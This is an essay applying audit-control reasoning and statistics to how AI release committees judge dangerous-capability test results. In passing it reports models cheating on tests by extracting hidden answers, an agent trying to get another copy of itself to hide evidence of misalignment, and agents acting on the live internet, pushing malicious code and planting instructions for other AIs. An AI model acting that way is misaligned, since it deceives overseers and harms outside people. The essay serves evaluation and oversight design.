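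A lower threshold makes it slower, but still possible, to pass by repeating the test. If a model must succeed in no more than 1 of 20 attempts to pass, a model at the limit has a 7 percent chance of passing each test, which rises to 30 percent over five tests and 51 percent over ten. The report would then show only the passing result. That result would be accurate, but the model would have succeeded in about 40 of 200 attempts over the ten tests.

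The first step is to include the results of every valid set of attempts in the total, however inconvenient they are. To exclude a set as invalid, someone has to show the fault from the records, and the same fault has to disqualify sets whose results the team liked. A team that checks for crashed servers only after bad results will find crashes only in those attempts. METR's reviewers noticed a mild version of this problem in Anthropic's selective follow-up of its staff survey.

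The second part is to plan the extra look. Each chance to pass adds risk, so the committee has to divide the 5 percent risk it was willing to take among the looks. For the invented test, the committee might plan to clear the model if it scores 0 in the first 20 attempts. Otherwise, the team would run 100 new attempts, and the model would be cleared if it scored 12 or fewer in those. A model at 20 percent would pass in about 3.7 percent of cases, or 5.8 percent if the second stage allowed 13. A model at 5 percent would finish after 20 attempts about a third of the time and would almost always pass in the end. The invented model, which scored 1 in 20, would go to the second stage, which would be the last.

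### What false alarms cost

With each lower threshold in this section, reviewers miss fewer dangerous models but carry out more needless investigations. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much an investigation costs.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests like the invented one, with 100 models at the 20 percent limit and 900 at 5 percent. Investigating at 2 or more successes instead of 4 or more catches about 34 more of the 100 but adds about 223 needless investigations. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile if missing one model at the limit is worse than about six and a half needless investigations. If only 10 models in 1,000 were at the limit, missing one would have to be worse than about 72 needless investigations.

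Investigating the invented result would take a few days of reading records, and perhaps 100 more attempts. At AISI's allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt, those could use 10 billion tokens, which may be one reason why testers run 10 attempts. But without an investigation, the developer could release a model without the safeguards its own policy requires. The threshold exists because the harm would be severe, so it is hard to believe that 72 investigations would be worse than such a release.

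The calculation changes if every alarm stops work. Anthropic delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen its security and safeguards. No actual or suspected incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer that expected to lose six weeks to each false alarm would be under heavy pressure to raise its threshold, or to blame alarms on harmless causes such as a slow server.

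It is better to keep the threshold low and the first response small. In the invented case, the committee can read the failed attempts and restrict the model's cyber abilities to vetted customers while the team runs the second stage. OpenAI could not begin with a small response for Astra, because its policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and waiting for certainty would have meant running the model for weeks without them.

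## How finely must the results be broken down?

The invented model scored 1 in 20, so it moves to a second stage of 100 new attempts. Before the team starts them, the committee should find out whether the first 20 attempts were all alike. This question concerns the level of aggregation, another factor on the PCAOB staff's list. The wholesaler's doubled order of $600,000 raises total sales for June by 15 percent, which a good month could explain. If ovens usually bring in $1 million a month, the same order raises oven sales by 60 percent, which few managers would ignore.

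The parts of a total can also carry different risks. In one of the staff's examples, the parts of a reserve for bad loans reflect different borrowers and rest on different methods, so a control that works for one part may not work for another. Inspectors also found audit firms that had tested controls at some of a company's locations and assumed the results held at the rest, without checking that the other locations used the same systems. A release committee makes the same mistake if it assumes a result from one test set-up holds in another.

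### From one score to a full transcript

The table lists seven levels of detail at which a release reviewer could work. These levels are inferred from how testers record results, because no auditing text defines them for AI.

| Level | What the reviewer sees in the invented case | What she could find there |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | The average of all dangerous-capability tests | Very little, because strong and weak areas offset each other |
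| Domain | Cyber results, apart from biology | One strong area among weak ones |
| Task | This network attack, apart from other hacking tests | A broken task that every model fails |
| Test set-up | Results for each set of tools, prompts and token limits | Weak tools pulling down the average |
| Attempt | 20 outcomes and the reason each attempt ended | A missing run, or a crash counted as a failure |
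| Step | How far each attempt got through the network | A model that usually stops just short |
| Transcript | Everything the model read, wrote and did | A mis-scored success, a refusal or a shortcut |

Examining results task by task can change them a great deal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a benchmark in which AI models act as airline customer service staff. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, and for tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often, since a better model should not do worse on a sound test. After checking each question by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as instructions that contradicted the answer key. Removing those tasks roughly doubled the average score of 13 models, from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers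 started from tasks that models failed, but another group had found many of the same faults. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is half what it should be can easily lead reviewers to conclude wrongly that a model is below the threshold.

The airline score is the chance that a model succeeds in all five tries. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records some developers' chemical and biological tests with results reported as "pass@5", which usually means at least one success in five tries. The earlier example model, which succeeds in 30 percent of tries, gets 83 percent on pass@5 but 0.2 percent on the airline measure. A reviewer who has the outcome of every attempt can calculate both scores.

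### Three time horizons from one set of attempts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and got three very different time horizons. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it tested with the same basic software.

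METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent interval, 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours.

Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes the model can't do the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes the trick is as good as a solution. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR can't spare many of these tasks, because its suite has only 31 of eight hours or more.

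METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A committee that saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known it needed this other evidence.

How to score cheated attempts depends on the threshold. Counting a stolen answer as a failure is defensible when the threshold concerns automating research, because stealing an answer is not research. But if the threshold concerns breaking into computer systems, digging a hidden file out of the test software is close to the ability being tested, and counting it as a failure would understate what the model can do. The committee should therefore see cheated attempts on a separate line, whichever rule produces the headline figure.

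### Two scores for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that they must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test set-up and 99.9 percent in another. The difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

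The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off. A reviewer would need to know both the harness and the reasoning setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent puzzled the company's staff, because the model had beaten much harder games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

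OpenAI's staff investigated the low score because it was unwelcome. A team that tests for dangerous abilities has less reason to question a low score, since it clears the model for release. So the committee has to ask why the score is low.

Mixing set-ups also produces false comparisons. Press coverage of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch story made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a large gain.

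ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness tests models on equal terms, which would help a committee member predict a new model's result from an older one's. The committee needs the higher figure for the capability determination, because the people it is worried about will use whatever features the developer offers.

### Ten runs out of 122

Pooling several models can hide which of them is the problem. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at two simulated networks with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. The total of 19 doesn't show how many cases each model accounted for. The incident concerned the models'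 behaviour, not a capability threshold, but a reviewer of either would have the same problem with a pooled total.

All 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, or 8 percent of the total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that any one of them has a low rate. If they shared the 44 runs evenly, each had about nine, and zero in nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

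Broken down further, most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. Another agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so a reviewer couldn't treat the nine runs as independent. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. A reviewer would want to see those runs separately, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

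No breakdown of the scores would have revealed this, because a score records only whether a model solved the network. AISI found out when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, which disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI then reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading.

### What the 5 percent concealed

Suppose the committee in the invented case asks for the results by test set-up. The team answers that none of its 15 attempts with default tools succeeded, and one of its 5 attempts with stronger tools did. The pooled success rate is 5 percent, but the rate with stronger tools is 20 percent, which is exactly the policy's limit. For the pooled rate, it would take three mis-scored successes to make "below" wrong. With stronger tools, the reported rate is at the limit without any scoring error.

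Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. The result also doesn't show that the stronger tools helped. If they made no difference, the only success in 20 attempts would still have fallen among those five a quarter of the time.

The other 15 attempts are more informative. A model at the limit would fail all 15 only 3.5 percent of the time, so the team could truthfully report "0 in 15 with default tools, below the threshold" and put the five attempts with stronger tools in an appendix. A breakdown can mislead as badly as a total if the team chooses which part to show. Attackers will use the best tools they can get, so the committee should base its determination on the results with the stronger tools.

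All 100 attempts in the second stage should therefore use the stronger tools. If the team kept the original mix of 75 attempts with default tools and 25 with stronger ones, it could clear a model whose success rate with the stronger tools was twice the limit. A model that never succeeded with the default tools but succeeded 40 percent of the time with the stronger ones would succeed 12 or fewer times in total, and be cleared, about 85 percent of the time.

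### Twenty breakdowns and a false alarm

A committee that sees the value of breaking results down may ask for them by tool, prompt, token limit, day and so on, and sooner or later one breakdown will look alarming by chance. If each of 20 independent breakdowns has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 60 tests, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out, the committee should expect three false alarms. Comparing models also adds tests quickly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of pairs among K models as K(K − 1)/2, so AISI's seven models would make 21.

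The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a group of tests, and statisticians control it by making each test stricter. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction when calculating intervals for small samples. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent over 20 independent tests, the correction sets the significance level for each test at 1 − 0.95^(1/20), about 0.26 percent.

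When groups of attempts are small, that strictness makes real problems much harder to detect. Suppose the committee looks at 20 groups of five attempts, and the model's true success rate is a harmless 5 percent in each. If two successes in a group raise an alarm, the committee will get at least one false alarm in 37 percent of reviews. If the alarm requires three successes, as the correction demands, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2 percent. But a group with a true rate of 20 percent reaches two successes only 26 percent of the time and three only 6 percent, so the corrected rule would miss almost every real problem of that size.

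A gentler method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It suits a committee deciding which transcripts to read first, because a few false alarms waste only some reading time.

Both kinds of correction protect the developer from needless investigations. The committee doesn't need them to guard against a false "below", as long as it clears a model only when every planned set-up rules out 20 percent. A model at the limit in any one set-up then has at most a 5 percent chance of being cleared, however many set-ups there are. The risk of a false "below" rises if someone picks the safest-looking set-up after seeing the results.

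The committee should fix a short list of breakdowns before testing and run enough attempts in each for a meaningful result. The software package described in *evalci* (2026) applies its corrections to every comparison between models, including those a user would rather not report, and a committee could hold its testing team to the same rule. The committee can still look at other breakdowns, but if one shows something unexpected, the team should test it with new attempts, because a pattern can't be confirmed with the same data that suggested it.

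### Who reads the transcripts?

Mis-scored successes and refusals may show up only in the transcripts, which can be very long. Kirgis and colleagues mention records of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), follows one agent's activity over 34.5 hours. The invented committee's budget of half an hour per failed attempt is realistic only if the attempts are short or the reader skips most of the text.

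Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, researchers from AISI, METR and elsewhere, accept in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that nobody can read every transcript in a large set. They suggest sampling at random or picking likely trouble spots, such as attempts that barely passed or failed, attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error, and suspiciously fast successes. Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some.

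The invented committee can use the breakdown by set-up to decide which recorded failures to read first. Suppose three of the 19 were really successes, and all three were among the four failures with stronger tools. A reader who picked four of the 19 at random would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whereas one who read the four with stronger tools would find all three. She should still read a few others at random, in case there are errors elsewhere.

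AI models can read far more than people can. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used them to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts and failures. Automated analysis also showed that one test set-up had leaked data to the model, and the researchers discarded its results. But somebody has to check an AI-written summary, just as the auditor had to check the computer reports behind the payroll review. PCAOB inspectors faulted firms that had not tested the logic of the queries behind such reports, and the prompt behind an AI-written summary corresponds to the query.

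Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. The leaderboard researchers checked a sample of the transcripts that the AI had flagged, which shows how many of its flags were correct but not how many problems it missed. A release committee should care more about the missed problems.

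Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing an AI reader's labels with human ones on transcripts not used to write its instructions. The committee could also plant errors by marking 29 transcripts of known successes as failures and checking whether the AI reader flags them. If it flags all 29, the committee can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten errors of that sort.

The AI that reads the transcripts shouldn't be the model under test. METR reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. AISI's agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to carry them out. A transcript might contain text meant to mislead an AI reader, so a person has to read some of the originals.

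Some transcripts contain working attacks or laboratory instructions and are too dangerous to circulate. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators. The whole committee could see the number of attempts, the set-up for each, how far it got and why it ended, since these details reveal little that would help an attacker. One or two members with the right expertise would read the full text. Somebody outside the testing team should do the redacting, because the team could otherwise remove evidence of its own mistakes.

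Restricted access can limit an outside reviewer's independence. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The least a committee should see

The breakdown a committee needs depends on what the threshold measures. The minimums in this table are inferences from the cases above and the thresholds.

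| What the threshold measures | Minimum breakdown for a finding of "below" |
|---|---|
| How often a model succeeds at a task, as in the invented case | Each set-up separately; every attempt and why it ended; transcripts of failures in the strongest set-up |
| Whether a model can do something at all, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Each target separately; the furthest step reached on each; transcripts of the closest failures |
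| How much a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons | Each stage of the work; novices apart from experts; single tries apart from the best of several; refusals apart from wrong answers |
| Whether a model can automate AI research | Each type of work and length of task; cheated attempts scored each way; every individual answer if the evidence is a staff survey |

An average across domains is too coarse for any of these sign-offs, because a model that is weak in biology can still be dangerous in cybersecurity. The minimum breakdowns are required only to conclude that a model is below the limit. If one planned set-up, tested with enough attempts, puts the model at or above the limit, the stronger safeguards apply, and the committee can leave the other breakdowns until later.

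## What is consistent performance when releases are few and each is different?

The PCAOB staff's list includes consistency of performance because a check that people carry out routinely and in the same way is generally more precise than a sporadic one. The wholesaler's finance manager can easily be consistent because she gets twelve sales reports a year in the same format. A release committee may meet only a few times a year, and by the next meeting the model, the tests and perhaps the policy have changed. The committee might read every failed attempt before one release and only the totals before the next.

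### How auditors treat rare events

The PCAOB staff say auditors should test the controls over a rare event if it has a reasonable chance of causing a material misstatement. Their examples include a company's analysis of whether its long-term assets have lost value, and its purchase of another business. An auditor can sometimes test these controls while auditing the event itself. For example, she can examine how managers reviewed the accounting for a purchase as she checks that accounting.

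A model release looks more like buying a business than like a month of sales. The facts are new each time, the deadline matters to managers, and the people who handled the last one may have moved on. But an auditor can compare a purchase price with the contract and the bank records, while a release committee has no such record of what a model can do. An outsider judging a release review therefore has even more reason than an auditor to watch it while it happens.

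The committee can't do identical work for different models, but it can keep six things consistent: the event that starts a review, the evidence, the criteria, the time allowed, the reviewers, and how it acts when refusing sign-off would hurt the company. This list is an inference from what the PCAOB staff ask about a review's design, and no auditing text divides the factor this way.

### What starts a review?

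METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists stated times for evaluations, such as before deployment or during training, among the features of developers' policies. How firmly a developer commits depends on the wording, which varies even within one company. The table compares two OpenAI documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from 28 September. The last row relies on a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

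| Event | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Release to outside users | Models in scope "undergo" tests before deployment | Regular practice, for models in scope |
| Development, and the period after release | Risk assessment "may take place" | Permission |
| Use inside the company | Covered "in some cases" | Partial |
| Continuing a large reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation "should be required" | Goal |
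| Further training that changes a model's abilities | OpenAI must revise its report on the model | Duty, but about the report, not the sign-off |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 was firmer about development, stating that OpenAI runs in-scope models through capability evaluations before deployment and during development. The newer framework serves a different purpose because it covers legal duties, but the two would give readers different impressions of whether a half-trained model needs a review.

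Internal use is the event a committee is most likely to overlook. OpenAI's November post treats it as a separate stage, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* relays OpenAI's reason. Internal use raises the risk because employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. A review held only at public release would come too late to address this risk.

The invented developer could avoid the ambiguity by listing triggers that anyone can observe, such as any further training, any new tool, a larger token allowance or staff getting access. A trigger like "significant change" would be worse, because the team that wants to release the model would probably decide what counts as significant.

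The drawback is the number of reviews. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could release better models more often, partly because advances in reasoning give models new abilities with less training. It responded by using automated tests that keep up with the faster pace and checking them with periodic deeper studies. The invented committee could similarly run the network attack after every change and hold a full review when the result changes or a new model arrives.

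### Training after the test

Auditors often test a control some months before the end of the year and then have to update the result, which they call a roll-forward. How much new evidence they need depends on the risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and whether anything significant has changed. Asking whether anything has changed may be enough for a low-risk control over a short gap. PCAOB inspectors criticised a team that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before the year end and then made only general inquiries.

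The roll-forward concerns controls rather than test results, but the same reasoning suits a model that keeps training after its evaluation. If the invented developer trains its model for two more weeks, emailing the training team to ask whether anything important changed would be equivalent to those general inquiries. A better update would be to make 20 new attempts on the final version with the strongest tools and investigate if 2 or more succeed. This rule misses few models at the limit.

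### The same evidence, enough time and comparable reviewers

OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It then weighs other evidence, such as expert testing and costly outside evaluations, and calls the determination a "holistic judgment". This lets reviewers investigate anything odd about a particular model, but two models with the same scores could receive very different amounts of scrutiny. The invented committee could set minimum checks for every release, such as the breakdown by set-up, a replay of the known solution and an attempt by someone outside the testing team, and let members add checks but not remove them.

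One of the few public figures on timing concerns an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model for several months before its launch. That doesn't show how long reviewers had between the last result and the decision, which is the period that shrinks when testing runs late.

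Accountants have more experience with this problem. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) examines reviews that depend heavily on judgement, such as reviews of asset values. The Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation for finance executives funded the study. Between April 2018 and October 2019, the researchers interviewed accounting staff at eight public companies (24 interviews) and those companies' audit teams (eight interviews), discussing three reviews at each company.

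Several companies fixed dates for each step of a review and tolerated little delay. One might label a step "q minus 2", meaning two days before the quarter closes. The researchers thought such timelines signalled that the control mattered and could provide built-in evidence that people had performed it.

Copying this directly would be a mistake, because a quarter ends on a fixed date but a developer chooses its release date. A timetable that counts back from the launch would cut the review short whenever testing overran, so the invented committee should count forward from the day it receives the last result. It should also allow more time when there is more evidence to read. A second stage of 100 attempts could leave about 95 failures, which would take nearly 48 hours to read at half an hour each.

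Fogarty and colleagues also recommend involving several people, preferably from different departments, to offset one reviewer's bias. They add that a company can lose experienced reviewers' judgement when those reviewers change jobs, and suggest recording how they reach their decisions.

Release committees can change quickly too. Under OpenAI's first framework, the chief executive appointed members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The testers may also change. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, a blog post relaying a Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI folded the team that ran its dangerous-capability evaluations into other groups. If that is right, the testing may have continued, but a good record under the old team would be weaker evidence about the new testers. PCAOB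 inspectors similarly faulted an audit team that relied on inquiry alone even though responsibility for reviewing and approving had changed.

### When the criteria change

Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, so two findings of "below" from those months may not mean the same thing. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three and kept only AI self-improvement among the abilities it tracks most closely, so an autonomy rating from before the split has no direct successor. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, and it expects its September guidelines for training to change too.

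Some of these changes are probably improvements. A committee can apply a bad criterion consistently and keep making the wrong decision, and OpenAI had reason to change its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But changes make it hard to compare releases. Suppose the invented developer lowers its limit from 20 to 10 percent between two models, and each model succeeds in 8 of 100 attempts. The first result rules out a success rate of 20 percent, but the second doesn't rule out 10 percent, so the records show one model as "below" and the other as "can't tell". A reader might conclude that the second model was more dangerous, though the two results are identical.

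When the criteria change, the committee should judge at least one release under both the old and new sets, much as METR ran the same models on its old and new test suites. Until it has done so, it should follow the stricter set. Otherwise a developer could loosen a criterion just as a model was about to fail it.

### When "no" is expensive

Fogarty and colleagues warn that pressure to meet an earnings target may lead a reviewer to discount bad news. A launch date or a competitor's new model can put similar pressure on a release committee. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it, subject to conditions, to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Two equally capable models could then need different safeguards because of what a rival did. At least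 OpenAI disclosed this option in advance, which is better than a committee quietly relaxing its standards.

The evidence on how OpenAI behaves under pressure is mixed. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the halt as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In November, however, California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The claim about culture is an allegation, and the halt followed an incident that was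 hard to ignore, so we can learn little from either about how OpenAI handles an ordinary review with a borderline result and a launch the following week.

A developer could look for the effect in its own records by noting, before each review, how costly a delay would be, but with few releases it would learn little. Suppose the invented committee has held eight reviews, four of them under heavy pressure, and opened investigations in three of the four calm reviews and one of the four pressured ones. If pressure made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 24 percent of the time. Only the most extreme split, four investigations to none, would be unlikely to occur by chance (1.4 percent).

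### What eight clean reviews prove

Suppose an auditor checks those eight invented reviews and finds that the committee followed its procedure every time. The upper bound used earlier for a model's success rate also applies to the committee's failure rate. With no failures in eight reviews, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 percent. A committee that failed to follow its procedure in 31 percent of reviews would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of following it in all eight.

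| Clean reviews in a row | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The wholesaler's manager completes 12 reviews in a year. At eight releases a year, the invented committee would need more than seven years to complete 59, and its policy and members would have changed several times by then. If the criteria changed after the fourth review, the auditor might reasonably count only the last four. Even with no failures in those four, the failure rate could be as high as 53 percent. With one failure in eight reviews, it could be as high as 47 percent.

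The auditor who checked all eight reviews knows what happened in them. The 31 percent is about what she can infer about the next one, and it depends on treating each review as an independent trial of the same control.

The eight reviews are even weaker evidence of whether the committee catches errors, because a review can catch a material error only if there is one. If just two of the eight sets of results contained such an error and the committee caught both, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78 percent. The committee needs more tests of its ability to catch errors than its releases provide, and it can create some.

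### A second panel

One way to test consistency is to have a second panel review the same original records, without the first panel's determination or the names of the people who made it. Auditors would consider this a form of performing the control again, the strongest kind of test. If the model is already public, the second panel may recognise it, so it is better to run both panels at once and compare their findings before the release.

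Comparing only the final determinations would yield one data point per release. The panels could instead record whether they would accept or investigate each test result. Suppose they both review 40 results, agree to accept 30 and investigate 4, and split on the other 6, with each panel wanting to investigate a different 3. They agree on 85 percent of the results. But each panel accepted 33 of the 40, so they would have agreed on about 71 percent even if each had chosen its 33 at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The developer could use the six splits to find where its criteria are unclear.

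Agreement between the panels doesn't prove that either is right. If each missed 30 percent of material errors independently, only 9 percent would get past both. But in practice they would read the same summaries, so if the scoring software had marked successes as failures, both would probably accept the wrong figure.

OpenAI took a step towards a second look on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an arrangement with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But this first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. It isn't a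 blind repeat of a capability determination, so it won't supply the measure of agreement described here.

### Planted errors

The other way is to test the committee with planted errors, as the committee might test an AI reader of transcripts. Someone outside both the committee and the testing team alters some of the files from an old release. In the invented case, they could mark three successful attacks as failures, delete four successful runs, or swap in results from an earlier version of the model. They leave other files unchanged, so that the committee can't get a perfect score by objecting to everything, and keep a sealed list of the changes. The committee then reviews the files on its normal schedule.

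Ten planted errors are more informative than ten ordinary releases, because each one tests whether the committee notices an error. If it finds 8 of the 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate is about 44 to 97 percent. If it also finds 4 genuine errors nobody knew about, and genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 5 genuine errors in total (4 ÷ 0.8), so about one remains. Genuine errors may well be harder to spot, since the person planting errors can only use kinds they have thought of.

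Planting errors in a live release would be more realistic, but someone might forget to remove one. Planting them in old files is safer, but reviewers who know nothing is at stake may be more relaxed than usual and free of the commercial pressure that might otherwise distort their judgement.

### Checking the determination later

After release, a developer can also compare its determination with what the model proved able to do. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Under EU rules, it also considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport. Fogarty and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback for accountants because it helps reviewers calibrate their next judgement.

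Suppose the invented developer tests its released model again after six months, using the best tools then available, and it succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts. The team should rerun the original set-up to find out whether the committee missed something or the tools improved. If the success rate is still about 5 percent, the newer tools explain the increase, and the committee's determination was reasonable but is now out of date. If the original set-up now also gives 25 percent, the first test was faulty and the committee missed the fault.

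This check works best when the committee has wrongly decided that a model is below the limit. If the committee wrongly decided that a model was above it, the safeguards would keep most users from showing what the model could do, and only a deliberate retest would reveal the mistake.

### How much should the committee write down?

Each of these methods depends on records, and the accountants in the 2020 study thought they already kept too many. Many felt that their auditors wanted a record of every piece of data, discussion and thought behind a review. For reviews that rest on judgement, more detail prompted more questions, and the answers needed more documentation. They doubted that the extra work improved the reviews. Some of it was useless, such as noting which school a reviewer had attended.

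The interviewees had an obvious interest in saying so, because their companies bear the cost, but most of them thought the law behind these audits had improved financial reporting. The researchers didn't interview regulators or inspectors, and they acknowledge that eight companies is a small set. They agree with the PCAOB staff that a reviewer's initials prove very little. They think an auditor often learns more by attending the meeting than by collecting the slides and calendar invitations, provided that managers haven't already settled everything in a meeting without her.

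The complaint applies to some release records much more than others. A long account of how each committee member weighed the evidence would probably add little, and people might write it with a future investigator in mind. But a second panel couldn't start without the list of runs, the model version, the scoring rules, the dates and the transcripts, and computers produce most of these anyway. They are also harder to replace than an accountant's records. The finance manager will do another review next month, with an auditor in the room if necessary, whereas a developer may retire a model and its test set-up within a year or so.

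Some written judgement is worth the effort. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. In the invented case, the committee could state those conditions in one sentence, saying that the finding of "below" applies to this version of the model, with these tools and this token allowance. Anyone who later changes one of them would know that the committee has to meet again.

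## How would an auditor judge a whole sign-off?

An auditor can judge how the six factors work together by imagining a specific material error and working out whether the review would stop it. In the invented case, the error is a finding of "below" for a model whose true success rate is 20 percent, exactly at the limit.

The committee stops this error only if four things happen in turn. The results have to contain signs of what the model can do, the signs have to be strong enough to make somebody investigate, the investigators have to find the right explanation, and the people in charge have to change the determination. The chance of catching the error is therefore the product of the four chances. Even if each step worked 90 percent of the time, the committee would catch only about 66 percent of such errors.

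Accounting researchers put this kind of reasoning into a formula in the 1970s. Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, restates a model by Barry Cushing, whose working paper on the subject was *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (1973). In simplified notation, the model for one control and one type of error is:

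R₁ = R₀s + R₀(1 − s)d + (1 − R₀)ec

R₀ and R₁ are the chances that a record is correct before and after the review. For a correct record, s is the chance that the reviewer raises no alarm, and d is the chance that she recognises a false alarm and leaves the record alone. For a wrong record, e is the chance that she raises an alarm, and c is the chance that she then corrects it. In a release sign-off, e covers the evidence and the decision to investigate, while c covers the investigation and the final decision.

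### One committee, designed twice

The table describes two invented versions of the release committee's review.

| Factor | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Confirm that the team followed its process | Find a result that would overturn "below" |
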